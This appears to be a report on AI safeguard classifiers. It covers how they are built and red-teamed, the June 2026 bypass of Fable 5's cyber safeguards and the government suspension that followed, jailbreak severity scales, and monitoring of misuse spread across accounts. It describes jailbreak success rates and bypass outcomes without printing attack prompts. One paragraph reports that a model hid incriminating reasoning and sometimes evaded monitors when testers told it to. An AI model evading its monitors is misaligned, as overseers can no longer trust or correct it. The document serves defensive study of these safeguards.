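*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's design, which dates from January 2025. The design starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language for what the classifier should block and allow. In the chemical weapons example, the blocked list includes acquiring, purifying and scaling up production of restricted chemicals, while the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. Without the allowed list, the classifier blocks too many harmless requests. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic added a middle category for uses that could be legitimate but are relevant to the threat.

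The researchers then turned the rules into training examples. They used a "helpful-only" model, one not trained to refuse, to write requests and answers in every category. They translated and paraphrased these examples and combined them with known jailbreaks to teach the classifier to recognise the same content in many forms. They also used another model to generate new attacks, and added a large pool of harmless text from contractors to limit false positives. If a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules, generate fresh examples and train a new classifier without changing the main model.

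The 2025 system had two classifiers, both of them language models with further training on this data. The input classifier scores the prompt. The output classifier's running score estimates whether the whole answer will turn out to be harmful, including the part the model has not yet written. If z(τ) is the raw score at token τ, and σ converts a raw score into a probability, the estimate after T tokens is

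p(T) = max σ(z(τ)), taken over all τ up to T.

The service stops the answer as soon as p(T) passes a threshold. Taking the maximum means the estimate can never fall, which suits the task because the service cannot undo a stop. The researchers found that training on the maximum alone could be unstable, so they started by training on each token's separate score and gradually shifted to the maximum.

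### What the 2025 tests measured

Anthropic recruited attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. Anthropic offered each of them up to $15,000 to find one jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model graded each answer against a checklist drawn from an unguarded model's answers, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail.

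Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions. When the researchers counted only answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, the best report answered five questions, and the best participant answered six across all their reports.

One report did seem to succeed, but the cause was a software error in the surrounding service, which let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged the answer.

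The prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service, too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second version with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted uses and a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. They tested it with automated attacks, including kinds absent from the classifiers' training data. The classifiers reduced the success rate of these attacks from 86 per cent, against a model with ordinary refusal training, to fewer than 5 per cent. Refusals on a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, though the increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions, and the system required 23.7 per cent more computation.

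The 2025 paper showed that robustness and practicality were each possible, but not that one system could have both. The prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attack but was too strict to use. The second version was practical enough to use, but the bounty participants never attacked it.

Sharma and colleagues also offer a rough model of why partial success may not be enough for an attacker. If making a weapon takes N steps and the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each, the chance of getting one at every step is 0.6^N, or about 0.6 per cent for 10 steps and 0.004 per cent for 20. The model is weak because it assumes the steps are independent. A method that works on one question will often work on the next, and an attacker who fails can try again.

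Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which 339 people got past an experimental set of chemical weapons classifiers on the first of eight questions. Four of them completed all eight, taking 50 hours on average and at least 33 hours each. On seven of the eight questions, successful jailbreaks produced less detail on average than an unguarded model, although participants had little reason to improve an answer once it had passed.

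Fifty hours is a real obstacle for a casual user but much less of one for a group that expects to spend months on a weapon, so Anthropic's case also depended on finding and fixing jailbreaks quickly. The company reported that it could train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, though deploying it might take days. In one experiment, training on variations of earlier attacks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent, but it also raised false positives on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent.

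Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or 36 to 73 days a year. Such intermittent access would hinder someone who needs steady guidance for weeks more than someone who could get a usable plan in one sitting. Anthropic accepted that its protection was weaker in the latter case, which it considered less likely.

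### Reading the question and the answer together

The 2025 design scored prompts and answers separately. Later testing showed this to be a weakness, because some answers look harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with its prompt.

A jailbreak counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older design and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier got all eight answers, and it took 100 hours.

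Jailbreaks that evade classifiers can also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent under one such attack and 49 per cent under another. Cunningham and colleagues find this only partly reassuring, because the gap between the two results suggests to them that attackers could find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

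The exchange classifier took 50 per cent more compute to run than the older pair, so the researchers put a lighter check in front of it. This first check screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. It can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal. In the first version of this arrangement, about 10 per cent of traffic went on to the second stage.

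The final version uses a linear probe for the first stage. A probe is a simple formula that takes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it writes, and adds them up with weights learned in training. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a mid-sized open-weight model, where a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. To stop one odd word from triggering a block, they average the probe's scores over 16 tokens in training and use a similar running average in service. When the probe sends an exchange to the second stage, the final score is

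z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier).

The two scores work well together because their errors tend to differ. But a probe needs access to the model's internals, so a company that only sends prompts to someone else's model and receives answers cannot add one.

| System | Computing cost, older design = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
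| Older design, separate classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and well supported. The paper compares its 0.05 per cent refusal rate with the 2025 rate of 0.38 per cent, but the older design's rate was 0.073 per cent in the paper's own comparison, so the like-for-like improvement is much smaller.

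The gain in robustness is less certain than the table suggests. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which could not be used to get answers to all eight questions. At the older design's rate, that many attempts would have produced three or four vulnerabilities. If they turned up at random at that rate, attackers would still find one or none about one time in nine. Bounty results can also overstate robustness. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the version with two stages and no probe, but experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

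### Ten dangerous requests in ten million

Even a much more accurate classifier has the same base-rate problem as content filters, because harmless requests vastly outnumber dangerous ones. In an invented example, a service handles 10 million requests, of which 10 seek help with a weapon. Its classifier catches 99 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones.

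| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | About 10 |
| Harmless | 9,999,990 | About 10,000 |

About one flag in 1,000 is genuine. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million for half of the flags to be genuine.

So a single flag is weak evidence about the person who triggered it. Closing every flagged account would punish about 1,000 innocent customers for each dangerous one. Reviewing every flag, at five minutes each, would take staff more than 800 hours. The automatic response therefore has to be tolerable to innocent customers, which is a strong argument for handing the request to a weaker model instead of refusing it.

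The 99 per cent in the example is also less reassuring than it looks, because failures cluster. The average catch rate can be high even if someone with a universal jailbreak succeeds almost every time, since clumsy attackers may always fail. If every harmful request instead had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, someone who needed 30 answers would have almost no chance of getting them all. For a capability threshold, it is more useful to measure how long a skilled attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak and how long it then keeps working.

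### One model released with and without the classifiers

In June 2026 Anthropic released the same weights under two names. It put Claude Fable 5 on general sale with new classifiers. It released Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a small group of vetted partners that defend critical software, an example of trusted access. Any difference in what the two groups can do comes from the protections around the model, so this is the clearest published case of a developer relying on guardrails for a general release.

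Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a test in which a model tries to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 trials (88.4 per cent), compared with 8.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model that takes over when Fable's classifiers detect a forbidden topic. In another test, on flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but after an average of 27 turns, so they did not always detect an attack from its opening steps. None of these runs included an attempt to evade the safeguards.

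The cyber safeguards use the two-stage design, in which a probe screens all traffic and a separate language model checks what the probe flags. Anthropic trained them on examples of forbidden cyber work, then on attacks that automated red-teamers generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because it considers those the main route to widespread abuse.

A customer cannot prevent a block but can influence what happens after it. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Through the programming interface, the request is refused with a stated reason by default, but the customer can choose to have another model take over. This arrangement meets the third of the six tests much better than an adjustable filter does. However, a blocked user can still get whatever help the fallback model provides, so Opus 4.8 has to be safe enough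 on its own.

The new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and "distillation", the large-scale copying of a model's abilities to train a rival. They relate to Anthropic's thresholds in different ways. The company treats Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, so it applies protections that include classifiers. It judged that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, but with much less confidence than for earlier models. It put the model in the lower of its two cybersecurity risk tiers but still added cybersecurity classifiers.

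Anthropic chose very broad coverage for its biology classifiers. Its earlier classifiers blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it was no longer certain this was enough. Anthropic therefore had Fable 5 redirect most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. This makes it harder to disguise a dangerous question as ordinary science, but it also keeps ordinary scientists from using the better model for these requests.

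Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. This figure includes requests that the company meant to divert, so it is not a false-positive rate. It is also not comparable with the 0.05 per cent in the 2026 paper, which counts single requests and covers a narrower range of topics. If the true figure was close to 5 per cent, about one session in 20 lost access to the stronger model at some point. That is bearable when a weaker model takes over, but would not be if the request were refused.

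### What testers found before the launch

The launch announcement said that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. According to the system card, however, most of that effort, about 100,000 attempts, went into a public competition against Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not against Fable 5. Participants found two jailbreaks, each working only on a single, simpler task. A private competition on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

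Anthropic says this evidence is limited because participants could not automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Real attackers can do both. Anthropic's own automated red-teamer, which could return to earlier points in a conversation, got Fable 5 to complete 5 per cent of a set of short offensive tasks, compared with 57 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 73 per cent for Opus 4.7, both under their default safeguards.

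The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made more progress. Within a few hours, its staff found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they had extended it to tasks in which the model acts as an agent, and the model sometimes completed several harmful steps. When Fable 5 went on sale, they were still working and had not reliably completed a long task. The institute cautioned that the time it took did not measure the safeguards' relative strength, because its staff had to adapt their methods to a new kind of test.

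Trajectory Labs, one of the private testers, used Opus 4.8 with Fable-like safeguards to exploit a Firefox flaw. The firm spent five days adapting a method from work on an earlier version of the safeguards. It found no universal jailbreak. Another partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no help with harmful single requests.

Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and it planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. This standard is modest compared with the frameworks' language about persistent misuse, because a determined group can keep trying for more than a few days. It can satisfy the second test only if Anthropic detects and fixes jailbreaks quickly, and the June 2026 bypass tested its ability to do both.

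### Narrower blocks in Fable 5.1

By September 2026, Anthropic had changed which requests it blocked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the same two-stage design, but Fable 5.1 lets every customer look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocks looking for them in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which most commercial software is distributed. This distinction helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders usually have the source code for their own software and attackers often do not. It is a rough proxy for intent, and Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to examine compiled programs.

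The company reports that Fable 5.1 blocks significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, though more than Claude Opus 5 does. The underlying model, Mythos 5.1, produced working Firefox attacks in 245 of 250 trials. Although this model is more dangerous than the previous one, Fable 5.1 resisted the automated red-teamer only about as well as Fable 5 did.

By then Anthropic was rating jailbreaks on four scales: how much ability they add, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily an attacker can find them. It had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. That doesn't rule out other jailbreaks, because a method that scores high on one scale and low on another may not be critical.

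Outside testing was again mostly favourable. Gray Swan, a security company, used an automated attacker to ask 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful answers to two of the dual-use ones. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone.

But Trajectory Labs also reported ten sessions of split misuse, in which Anthropic's policy allowed every request made to Fable 5.1. Four ended in a working attack after a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well without Fable. If so, the added risk is small, but a more accurate classifier would still not prevent split misuse, because each request it sees is permitted and the harmful purpose appears only elsewhere.

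### OpenAI's safeguards for Astra

OpenAI put more of its protection inside the model. After its August warning about Astra, the company confirmed that the finished model was its first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released the model in September 2026.

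Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the public version was limited at launch to defensive work, such as reviewing code for security, and could not be used to create exploits. OpenAI had planned to give the model's advanced cyber abilities first to a group of testers and then to more defenders through a trusted access programme. To a customer, this looks much like the split between Fable and Mythos.

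OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, partly by using other models to generate attacks. It also trained the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. This combines the two kinds of safeguard, since the service identifies the user and the model refuses the request. It helps with the base-rate problem because the company can be stricter with a small group without making the model worse for everyone else.

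OpenAI ran its published jailbreak evaluations on the model without its production classifiers, to measure one layer of its defences. In one test, an adaptive attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it never gives unsafe help, which is a suitably hard standard for persistent misuse. Astra did better than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI states that the classifiers make successful jailbreaks much harder still, but these evaluations cannot show by how much. Anthropic's launch tests, by contrast, show how the guarded system performed, but much less about how well the model alone would have resisted the same attacks.

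OpenAI's and Anthropic's classifiers both screen conversations in stages. Cunningham and colleagues describe earlier OpenAI systems in which a fast filter detects whether a conversation concerns a high-risk subject, such as biology, and a classifier that uses more compute then examines only those conversations. Anthropic's first stage instead looks directly for jailbreak attempts.

OpenAI also monitors all use of Astra that involves software tools, looking for harmful actions the model takes of its own accord rather than misuse by users. This monitoring relies partly on the reasoning the model writes before it acts. OpenAI reports that Astra controls this reasoning better than its predecessor did and includes less incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI has seen evasion mainly in tests that asked for it, but the finding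 is a reason for caution about any guardrail that relies on a model's own account of what it is doing.

### The model was still refusing

All of the deployed systems described here kept their refusal training. When Anthropic explained how it met its ASL-3 standard, it counted that training and the classifiers as separate layers of defence. The red-teaming results therefore reflect a combination of safeguards, and it is difficult to say how much each contributed.

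Sharma and colleagues made the most direct attempt to separate them. They reran a sample of prompts from their 2025 bounty on several set-ups and measured how often each set-up gave at least half the detail of an unguarded answer.

| Set-up | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No refusal training and no classifiers | About 16% |
| Refusal training only | About 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
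| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

On these figures, the classifiers provided nearly all of the protection. However, the prompts came from people attacking a guarded system, and many of the prompts changed the meaning of the original questions to get past it. This is probably why even the model with no safeguards gave so few answers that counted. The classifiers were also added to a model that already refused some harmful requests, so the table has no result for classifiers alone.

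Refusal training can still prevent most harmful responses when a model has no classifiers. Without any deployment safeguards, Mythos 5 gave harmless responses to 97.09 per cent of harmful single requests across 16 policy areas. Fable 5, with its classifiers on, scored about the same, at 96.94 per cent, because the classifiers don't cover most of those areas. Someone who got past Fable's classifiers would still have faced a model trained to refuse, as the UK institute's testers did.

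That inner layer can also change between versions. The equivalent figure for Fable 5.1, again without the production safeguards, was 94.67 per cent, and Anthropic found the model somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that make a harmful request look legitimate. A classifier that passed its tests with one model therefore needs testing again with the next, even if the classifier itself is unchanged.

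## The bypass of Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026

Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later under an order from the US government. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past its cyber safeguards. Nolan reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (2026) that this was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Both sides accepted that the model had done something its safeguards should have blocked, but they disagreed about whether it mattered and had no agreed standard for deciding.

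### From release to suspension

Amazon hosts Claude on its cloud, has a large investment in Anthropic and trains its own models. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to share its researchers' report. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. It is unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative. Nolan cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

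The researchers' prompts had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and, without explaining the threat, gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with some safeguards lifted. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and contained no details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

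The order barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies that the order could also cover indirect access, so a company could breach it if an internal tool passed a foreign employee's request to one of the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

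An export control was an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because a jailbreak works as well for Americans as for anyone else. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, Fable 5 would have stayed on sale to US citizens with the bypass still working. The order removed the risk only because Anthropic could not do this and had to withdraw the model from every customer. Those affected included hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK, according to the British member of parliament Al Carns.

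### Two readings of the Amazon report

White House officials believed that a safeguard had failed on a uniquely dangerous model. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the bypass as isolated and was "overly confident". Semafor reported that the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique, but it was unclear what evidence officials had. Anthropic said that the White House had never raised this suspicion in their conversations.

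The officials had some reason to worry. In Anthropic's tests, the model without its classifiers had turned Firefox crashes into working attacks about ten times as often as Claude Opus 4.8. If the bypass had given users that ability, it would have been a serious failure of the safeguards.

Anthropic denied that the bypass had done this. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reports giving the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. Every model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model on its list, could produce the one demonstration of an exploit.

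Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reached a similar view. Anthropic had given her the report and asked for her opinion. According to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes, she said that Anthropic was not paying her. Moussouris helped negotiate export-control exemptions for defensive security work and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes the behaviour as defensive work that security teams do every day. Fortune (2026) reported that she found the bypass easy but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using the technique. She and others in the industry signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, although she appears to have been the only outside expert who had read the report.

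Anthropic's comparison is good evidence of what the Amazon researchers obtained, but weaker evidence of the technique's limits. According to Luta Security, the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. If weaker models can find all of those flaws, the test cannot show whether the technique would have worked on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. It also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's assessment makes a large undetected gap in the safeguards less likely, but the public has only Anthropic's summary of it.

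Anthropic also objected to the standard behind the order. It argued that a narrow bypass should not be enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt all new frontier releases. The wording of the safety frameworks supports Anthropic's objection, since they do not require perfect safeguards. Before Fable 5 launched, the UK AI Security Institute had arguably got further than this bypass, when its staff got the model to help with exploiting software flaws.

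Later evidence also suggests that other companies would have failed a no-bypass rule. In July, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards on Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Fable 5 had its new classifier by then, so the result does not show how the June version would have performed.

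An administration official had already told Axios that Anthropic was treated differently because other models were not as capable as Mythos. This is a reasonable principle, because the same gap in a safeguard matters more when the model is more capable. But by that principle, a bypass is serious only if it gives users some of the extra capability, and nothing made public about the Amazon report shows that this one did.

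### The return of the two models

The government let Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, return before Fable 5. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Wingrove and Metz reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, which stayed off the market. The likely reason is that Mythos 5 went only to a small group of approved cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, whereas anyone could buy Fable 5. If so, officials relied more on vetting users than on a classifier for at least four days.

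The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned the next day to Anthropic's own services (the Claude Platform, Claude.ai, Claude Code and Claude Cowork). Anthropic promised access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible" but gave no dates. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* described the rollout on those three platforms as under way. In a follow-up post in early July, Anthropic said the model was available to all users globally.

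### What the repair changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the behaviour described in the Amazon report. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic says the model may still give information in a very small fraction of cases, but that this information is too general to help an attacker. The 99 per cent figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a new one.

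The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She was wrong that it couldn't be fixed, at least for the technique in the report, but right that a fix would have a downside.

The benefit of the repair is less obvious. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which, in Anthropic's comparison, could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit. If that comparison is right, the repair barely hindered an attacker who wanted the results in the Amazon report. Its value would be in stopping anyone from extending the technique to harder targets. Anthropic later relaxed its position by narrowing the blocks in Fable 5.1.

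### The safety margin

Anthropic's argument that the bypass was minor depends on what it calls a safety margin. The company sets its cyber classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. Fable 5 launched with a much wider margin than any earlier Claude model, which meant more false positives.

Anthropic's follow-up post divides cyber requests into four categories.

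| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, authorised test attacks on a client's systems, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot | Block it until Anthropic can limit access to known legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large share as a margin |
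| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches | Allow it, though the margin will catch some requests by mistake |

Jailbreaks differ in how far they get past safeguards. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifier would normally block, but only to a request inside the margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak gets furthest. Anthropic classified every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor.

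A margin makes sense for a classifier that will sometimes make mistakes. It gives the developer warning, because attackers are likely to get answers to the harmless requests it blocks before they get answers to the dangerous ones. But it also makes a bypass hard to interpret. Outsiders can see that the model answered a request it normally refuses, but not whether the developer considered that request dangerous or blocked it only as a precaution. Anthropic published the table's categories after the controls had ended, too late to help anyone judge the Amazon report when it arrived.

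The boundary between the two middle categories will also move, because whether finding a flaw counts as high-risk or low-risk depends on what other widely available models can find. Anthropic therefore has to keep testing its competitors' models to know which findings its own classifier should treat as high-risk.

### A scale for jailbreak severity

Anthropic later rated jailbreaks of Fable 5.1 on four scales that began as a proposal for the whole industry. In its 30 June post, it listed the scales as capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability, and said it was drafting the details with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools attackers already have, including weaker AI models.

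The July draft turns these scores into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. The assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can then raise but not lower. For example, they could raise it if the developer has no quick way to repair the flaw, or if a single output is dangerous enough on its own, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

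If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw just before then, so a jailbreak that led a model to find it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

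If Anthropic's comparison of models is right, the Amazon bypass would also score zero for capability gain and rank as CJS-0, the bottom of the scale, even though the finding led to Fable 5 being taken off the market. That rating may be correct, but Anthropic ran the comparison behind it and drafted the scale within weeks of the dispute over its own model. The zero rule also rewards testing on easy targets, because an assessor who tries a jailbreak only on simple flaws will find no capability gain, even if the technique would work on harder ones. A fair score needs tests on problems that weaker models cannot solve.

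In November, after the dispute had ended, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system that grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, as Ferreira reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026). It is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. The Forum's members include Anthropic and the three hosts that helped to draft the original proposal, so the industry body seems to have taken up an idea that began with one developer. The system was still a proposal, and its scores would not bind governments.

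### How fast a repair can be

Anthropic's case for relying on classifiers depends on repairing them quickly. In June, the government reportedly allowed 90 minutes. Based on the times Anthropic gave in 2025 for its weapons classifiers, that would have covered training and evaluation only in the best case, with no time for deployment. Anthropic could meet the deadline only by switching the models off.

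The 18 days under export controls are not a good measure of repair time, because Anthropic spent part of that period reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon and has not said when the new classifier was ready. The episode does show that technical speed may matter less than how long people take to agree that a repair is needed. Anthropic has since set up a round-the-clock team to watch for jailbreak reports. It promises to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity, but in June severity was what the parties disputed.

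Developers also need to receive reports of jailbreaks. Anthropic now has a programme through which anyone can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can tell other affected companies, and can publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* calls the programme unusually transparent but criticises it for not paying researchers and for excluding jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons. Most developers exclude all jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

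### Who decides that a safeguard is adequate

Under the frameworks, the developer decides whether its safeguards are sufficient for release. Anthropic made that decision before 9 June, after outside testing. A source close to the company told Axios that the government had known of the planned release and had not objected. The government overruled Anthropic three days after the launch. Neither Anthropic nor the government based its decision on a published measure of how much leakage was acceptable.

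Anthropic does not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe release. It objected to the process, which it wanted set out in law and based on technical facts. After the controls ended, it promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release. This should reveal disagreements earlier, when a delay harms customers less, but the arrangement is voluntary and does not settle who prevails if the testers and the developer disagree.

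Other developers soon felt the effects. In late June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. One person described the June order to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models' capabilities but chose not to publish it. The public therefore cannot check which models the government considers dangerous enough to need its approval, or whether it judges every developer by the same standard.

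## Misuse spread across many requests and accounts

Misuse split across several requests can get past a classifier that judges each request correctly. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A person asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. The company's own security staff might ask the same questions in their routine work.

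Nothing in either request distinguishes the attacker from the security staff. Cross-request monitoring can look for differences in the wider history, but only if someone keeps records, and many business customers want their providers to keep none. Anthropic and OpenAI spent much of 2026 trying to reconcile monitoring with that demand.

### How weak evidence adds up

In an invented example, one customer in 100,000 is working on an attack, so the odds of misuse start at 1 in 100,000. Each request the attacker sends is only slightly suspicious: an attacker is 1.3 times as likely to send it as an ordinary customer is. By Bayes' rule, each such request multiplies the odds by 1.3, so after n linked requests they are

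odds(n) = 1.3^n / 100,000.

| Requests linked | Odds of misuse |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 in 77,000 |
| 9 | About 1 in 9,400 |
| 22 | About 1 in 310 |
| 30 | About 1 in 38 |
| 44 | About even |

If a guardrail judges each request alone, the odds that a customer is an attacker stay at the value in the first row. A monitor with the full history reaches even odds at the 44th request, and about half of the customers it flagged at that point would be attackers. But if the attacker splits 45 requests among five accounts, with nine on each, the odds for any one account never rise above about 1 in 9,400. A service that acted on odds that low would flag thousands of innocent customers for every attacker. If the service can link the five accounts, the odds rise to about 1.3 to 1.

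The evidence also builds up slowly. An attacker who needs only 30 answers will have finished while the odds are still 1 in 38.

The calculation assumes that the requests are independent evidence, meaning that an ordinary customer who has sent one slightly suspicious request is no more likely than anyone else to send another. That is wrong for some customers. A penetration tester, whom clients pay to find flaws in their systems by attacking them, may send dozens of these requests, and those after the first few add little evidence. If only the first ten counted, the odds would stop at about 1 in 7,300. Linking accounts can mislead a monitor in a similar way, because five security researchers in one office may look like one attacker with five accounts. A useful monitor therefore has to judge whether the requests fit together into a harmful project, as well as count them.

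### An experiment with and without memory

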